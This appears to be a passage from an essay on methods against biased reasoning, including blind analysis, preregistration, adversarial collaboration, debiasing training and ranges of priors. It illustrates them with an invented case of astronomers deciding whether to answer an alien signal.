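People can't steer an analysis towards the answer they want if they don't know which choices lead to it. In the early 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees without telling him the exact figure, and he measured it only after finishing the rest of the work. Many physicists now have a computer add a secret number to the data and remove it only after they have made every decision about the analysis. This method, called blind analysis, guards against both a biased reading of the evidence and stopping when the result looks right.

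Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015) reports on a review by Australian biologists of 900,000 experiments, in which non-blind experiments gave results 27% stronger than blind ones. The researchers' wishes may not explain the whole difference, since those who use blinding may also be more careful in other ways.

Readers could interpret an alien message without knowing that it is the real one. A colleague could write several other messages to fit different motives, mix the real one among them, and ask the readers which motive each one suggests. The readers would then have to judge the real message by the same standard as the invented ones.

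Writing down predictions and methods in advance is easier to arrange. An analysis involves many choices. Horizons' *Same data, different conclusions* (2024) describes a project in which 19 analysts worked independently on the same data. They measured a person's status by job title, whether the person had a PhD, number of citations and other figures. Someone free to try all of these could keep whichever gave the preferred answer, perhaps without noticing why they chose it.

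Some evidence suggests that commitment in advance matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome before they began, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, and later treatments had to improve on better existing care, but the fall is so large that advance registration probably contributed to it.

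The likelihoods are the most important thing to write down when estimating motives, because an estimator who sets them after reading a message can make almost any message seem reassuring.

### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say in advance what each side expects. Often a neutral group runs the test, and everyone agrees to publish the result whatever it is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea, hoping it would replace the usual exchange of critiques and replies. The method uses each side's bias to check the other's, so it can catch a slanted list or an unfair test that neither would notice alone.

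In one large example, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on experiments for which they predicted different brain activity, and other laboratories ran them on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, went against important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, but the failed predictions are now on public record.

Agreement is even less likely when the observation that would settle the question is far in the future. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute described a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They identified developments in the next few years that would change their minds, but even the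 best of these would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Each side mainly gained a better understanding of what the other expected and why.

An organisation can also appoint one of its own members as a critic. The Dutch police did this after the wrongful conviction that Lenz and colleagues used in their experiment. An investigator from outside the team checks whether the evidence supports the team's theories and whether the team dropped other theories too soon. Research suggests this practice can encourage critical thinking, but the effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team's leader is to criticism. An appointed critic may also argue less well than someone who really disagrees.

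### Training people to be less biased

All these procedures take effort each time, so training that made people less biased in general would be useful. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute session to more than half of one European country's national risk analysts and to a group of master's students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on general ones. But there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Both groups also still showed considerable bias.

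Randomised trials suggest that teaching students to avoid cognitive biases usually has a small effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 such trials and gives an estimated average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. The reviewers rated every trial's methods as having an unclear or high risk of bias, and it's uncertain whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom.

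Longer courses may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students in semester-long classes that included debiasing training with students in philosophy classes that did not. In the four cases where the training worked, the effects were above 0.8 standard deviations and lasted up to 16 months. The training didn't reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Few people will take a semester of classes before estimating an unfamiliar mind's motives, so checking each estimate still seems more practical than relying on a better-trained estimator.

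### Reporting several priors

When reasonable people start from different priors, an estimator can compute the answer under each defensible prior and report the range. In the first example, that means reporting a probability of 0.22 to 0.74 that the sender is predatory, instead of only 0.48. This guards against choosing the prior that gives the preferred result.

A prior is defensible if someone could give reasons for it without knowing the answer it leads to. This test has to exclude some priors, or the evidence will hardly matter. If we allow every prior probability of hostility from 0.001 to 0.999, an observation that favours hostility by 8 to 1 leaves probabilities from 0.008 to 0.9999. We would have learned a lot under any one prior, but the range would be almost as wide as before.

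Some philosophers go further and say that a range can correctly describe what a person believes, even when that person is thinking perfectly clearly. This is the theory of imprecise probabilities. Suppose we would as readily bet that a sender is friendly as that a fair coin will land heads. If our probability that the sender is friendly were exactly 0.5, we should prefer to bet on the coin once it was weighted to land heads 51% of the time. Most people would still be unsure which bet to take. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 describes this indecision better than 0.5 does, and it doesn't require us to explain why we chose 0.5 and not 0.48.

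Defenders of single priors reply that this shows only that people don't know their own probabilities very precisely. They can also explain the difference between the coin and the sender by how readily each probability changes with new evidence. After two heads, the probability of heads is still 0.5 for a coin we know is fair, but 0.75 under Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias. On this view, using a range complicates the theory for no good reason.

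In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue against representing uncertainty as a range of probabilities. Suppose one bet loses $10 if the sender is friendly and wins $15 if it isn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A person with a single probability will accept at least one of them, because the first is favourable whenever the probability of friendliness is below 0.6 and the second whenever it is above 0.4. A person with a range from 0.1 to 0.9 can turn down both, because each is unfavourable under some probability in the range, and so miss the certain gain. A defender of ranges can answer that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them together. That works here, but it means that anyone using a range needs an additional rule for making decisions.

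Someone who thinks a single prior is enough can still use a range of priors to check whether their choice matters. The dispute affects what we do only when different priors in the range would lead us to different actions.

### An invented case: whether to answer a signal

This case, including its numbers, is illustrative. Astronomers detect an artificial signal from a star 30 light years away. They have decoded the first part, a request for a reply, but not the second.

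They first define the question, whether to answer or stay silent for now, and then set the stakes. They count the benefit of answering a well-disposed sender as 1 and the damage a harmful sender would do as 100, but they think only one in ten harmful senders could reach us and would come only if we answered. The expected damage from answering a harmful sender is therefore 10, so answering is worthwhile only if well-disposed motives are more than ten times as probable as harmful ones. Writing the stakes down separately helps keep them from influencing the probability estimates.

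Next they list three welcome motives, the opposite of each, a sender with no interest in whoever answers, and a catch-all. They weight the list in two ways. In the first, they reserve 0.2 for the catch-all, divide the rest equally among the three pairs and the uninterested sender, and split each pair evenly. In the second, they consider what a long-lived technological civilization probably needed, and so give more weight to the two motives that involve acquiring knowledge and resources and less to hurting strangers, which brings little advantage.

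They also choose a diagnostic observation before they decode the rest of the signal. They will call the message open if it tells us a good deal that we can check and use without replying. A sender that wanted to take what we have would seldom share that much, though it might do so as bait.

| Candidate motive | Prior, equal shares | Prior, from the process | Likelihood of an open message |
|---|---|---|---|
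| Help those who answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Hurt those who answer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Trade for knowledge and resources | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Take knowledge and resources | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Be safe by reassuring neighbours | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Be safe by destroying neighbours | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| No interest in whoever answers | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Something else | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

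Most of the astronomers would like to answer, so they ask which weights they would have chosen if they had wanted to stay silent. Only the weights for trading and taking would change. The second method gives trading more weight, but the reason given, that knowledge and resources are useful, supports both equally. The astronomers keep the original weights and add a third set that gives trading and taking 0.20 each.

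Then they decode the second part, and it is open. With equal shares, the well-disposed motives contribute 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.17 to the probability of the message, and the harmful ones contribute 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04. The uninterested sender adds 0.01 and the catch-all adds 0.04, for a total of 0.26. The probability of a harmful motive is 0.04 / 0.26, or 15%, if unknown motives are harmless, and 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%, if they are all harmful.

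| Weights | Unknown motives | Probability of a harmful motive | Odds of well-disposed to harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Harmless | 15% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Equal shares | Harmful | 31% | 2.1 to 1 |
| From the process | Harmless | 9% | 9.1 to 1 |
| From the process | Harmful | 21% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Added after the swap | Harmless | 11% | 6.9 to 1 |
| Added after the swap | Harmful | 24% | 3.1 to 1 |

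The astronomers report a range of 9% to 31%. None of the odds reaches 10 to 1, so they stay silent without having to agree on a prior. But the most favourable calculation comes close, and it would support answering if only one harmful sender in twelve could reach us because of a reply, since the odds would then need to be 8.3 to 1.

They also ask what could change their minds. They can't question the sender without replying, but they can listen for a third civilization that has long been in contact with it. They put the chance of hearing one at 0.3 if the sender is well disposed and 0.05 if it is harmful, since a harmful sender would seldom leave such a neighbour alone. Hearing one would multiply all the odds by six, raising even the lowest to about 13 to 1, and all six calculations would then support answering.

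### The same case with a wish in it

Now suppose an astronomer who is eager to answer reads the whole message and then estimates the sender's motive alone. She lists four pleasant motives (helping, teaching, trading and seeking company) and one called "hostile", and gives each a prior of 0.2. The message is so generous that she thinks a hostile sender would write it only 5% of the time, compared with 60% for a sender with any of the other motives. Her odds that the sender is friendly are then 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.2 × 0.05, or 48 to 1, and she recommends answering.

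No single step looks outrageous, but the procedure corrects three of them. Adding mirror images puts as many harmful motives on the list as welcome ones, which reduces the odds to 12 to 1, at which she would still answer. Using the likelihoods the team wrote down before decoding the message reduces them to 4.3 to 1, because the team had allowed for bait when nobody knew how attractive the message would be. Adding the catch-all reduces them to 2.1 to 1 if unknown motives are harmful.

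If all the astronomers had shared her wish from the start, they might have written down a likelihood of 0.05 for every harmful motive before decoding anything. Committing to those numbers in advance would then have preserved the bias. To avoid this, they would have needed someone who wanted to stay silent to help set the numbers.

### Blind spots and overcorrection

People are poor judges of whether they need these procedures. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked participants to compare their own bias with the average person's. Both the analysts and the students rated themselves less biased than average, and these ratings had practically no correlation with the confirmation bias they showed. The training reduced this blind spot somewhat but didn't remove it. A group that used the procedures only for members who feel biased would therefore leave out others who may be just as biased.

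It is also risky to correct an estimate by guessing how biased it is. Suppose someone puts the odds of a hostile sender at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She suspects that her hopes have halved the odds, so she doubles them and gets 33%. If her hopes had no effect, she has introduced a bias in the other direction. Repeating the estimate with a mirror-image list or likelihoods written in advance is safer, because the number changes only if the new list or likelihoods give a reason to change it.

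Institutions can also overcorrect. Western intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, but by 2003 they were overestimating Iraq's weapons. In 2004 the Butler review, the official British inquiry into intelligence on Iraqi weapons, found that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced later assessments.
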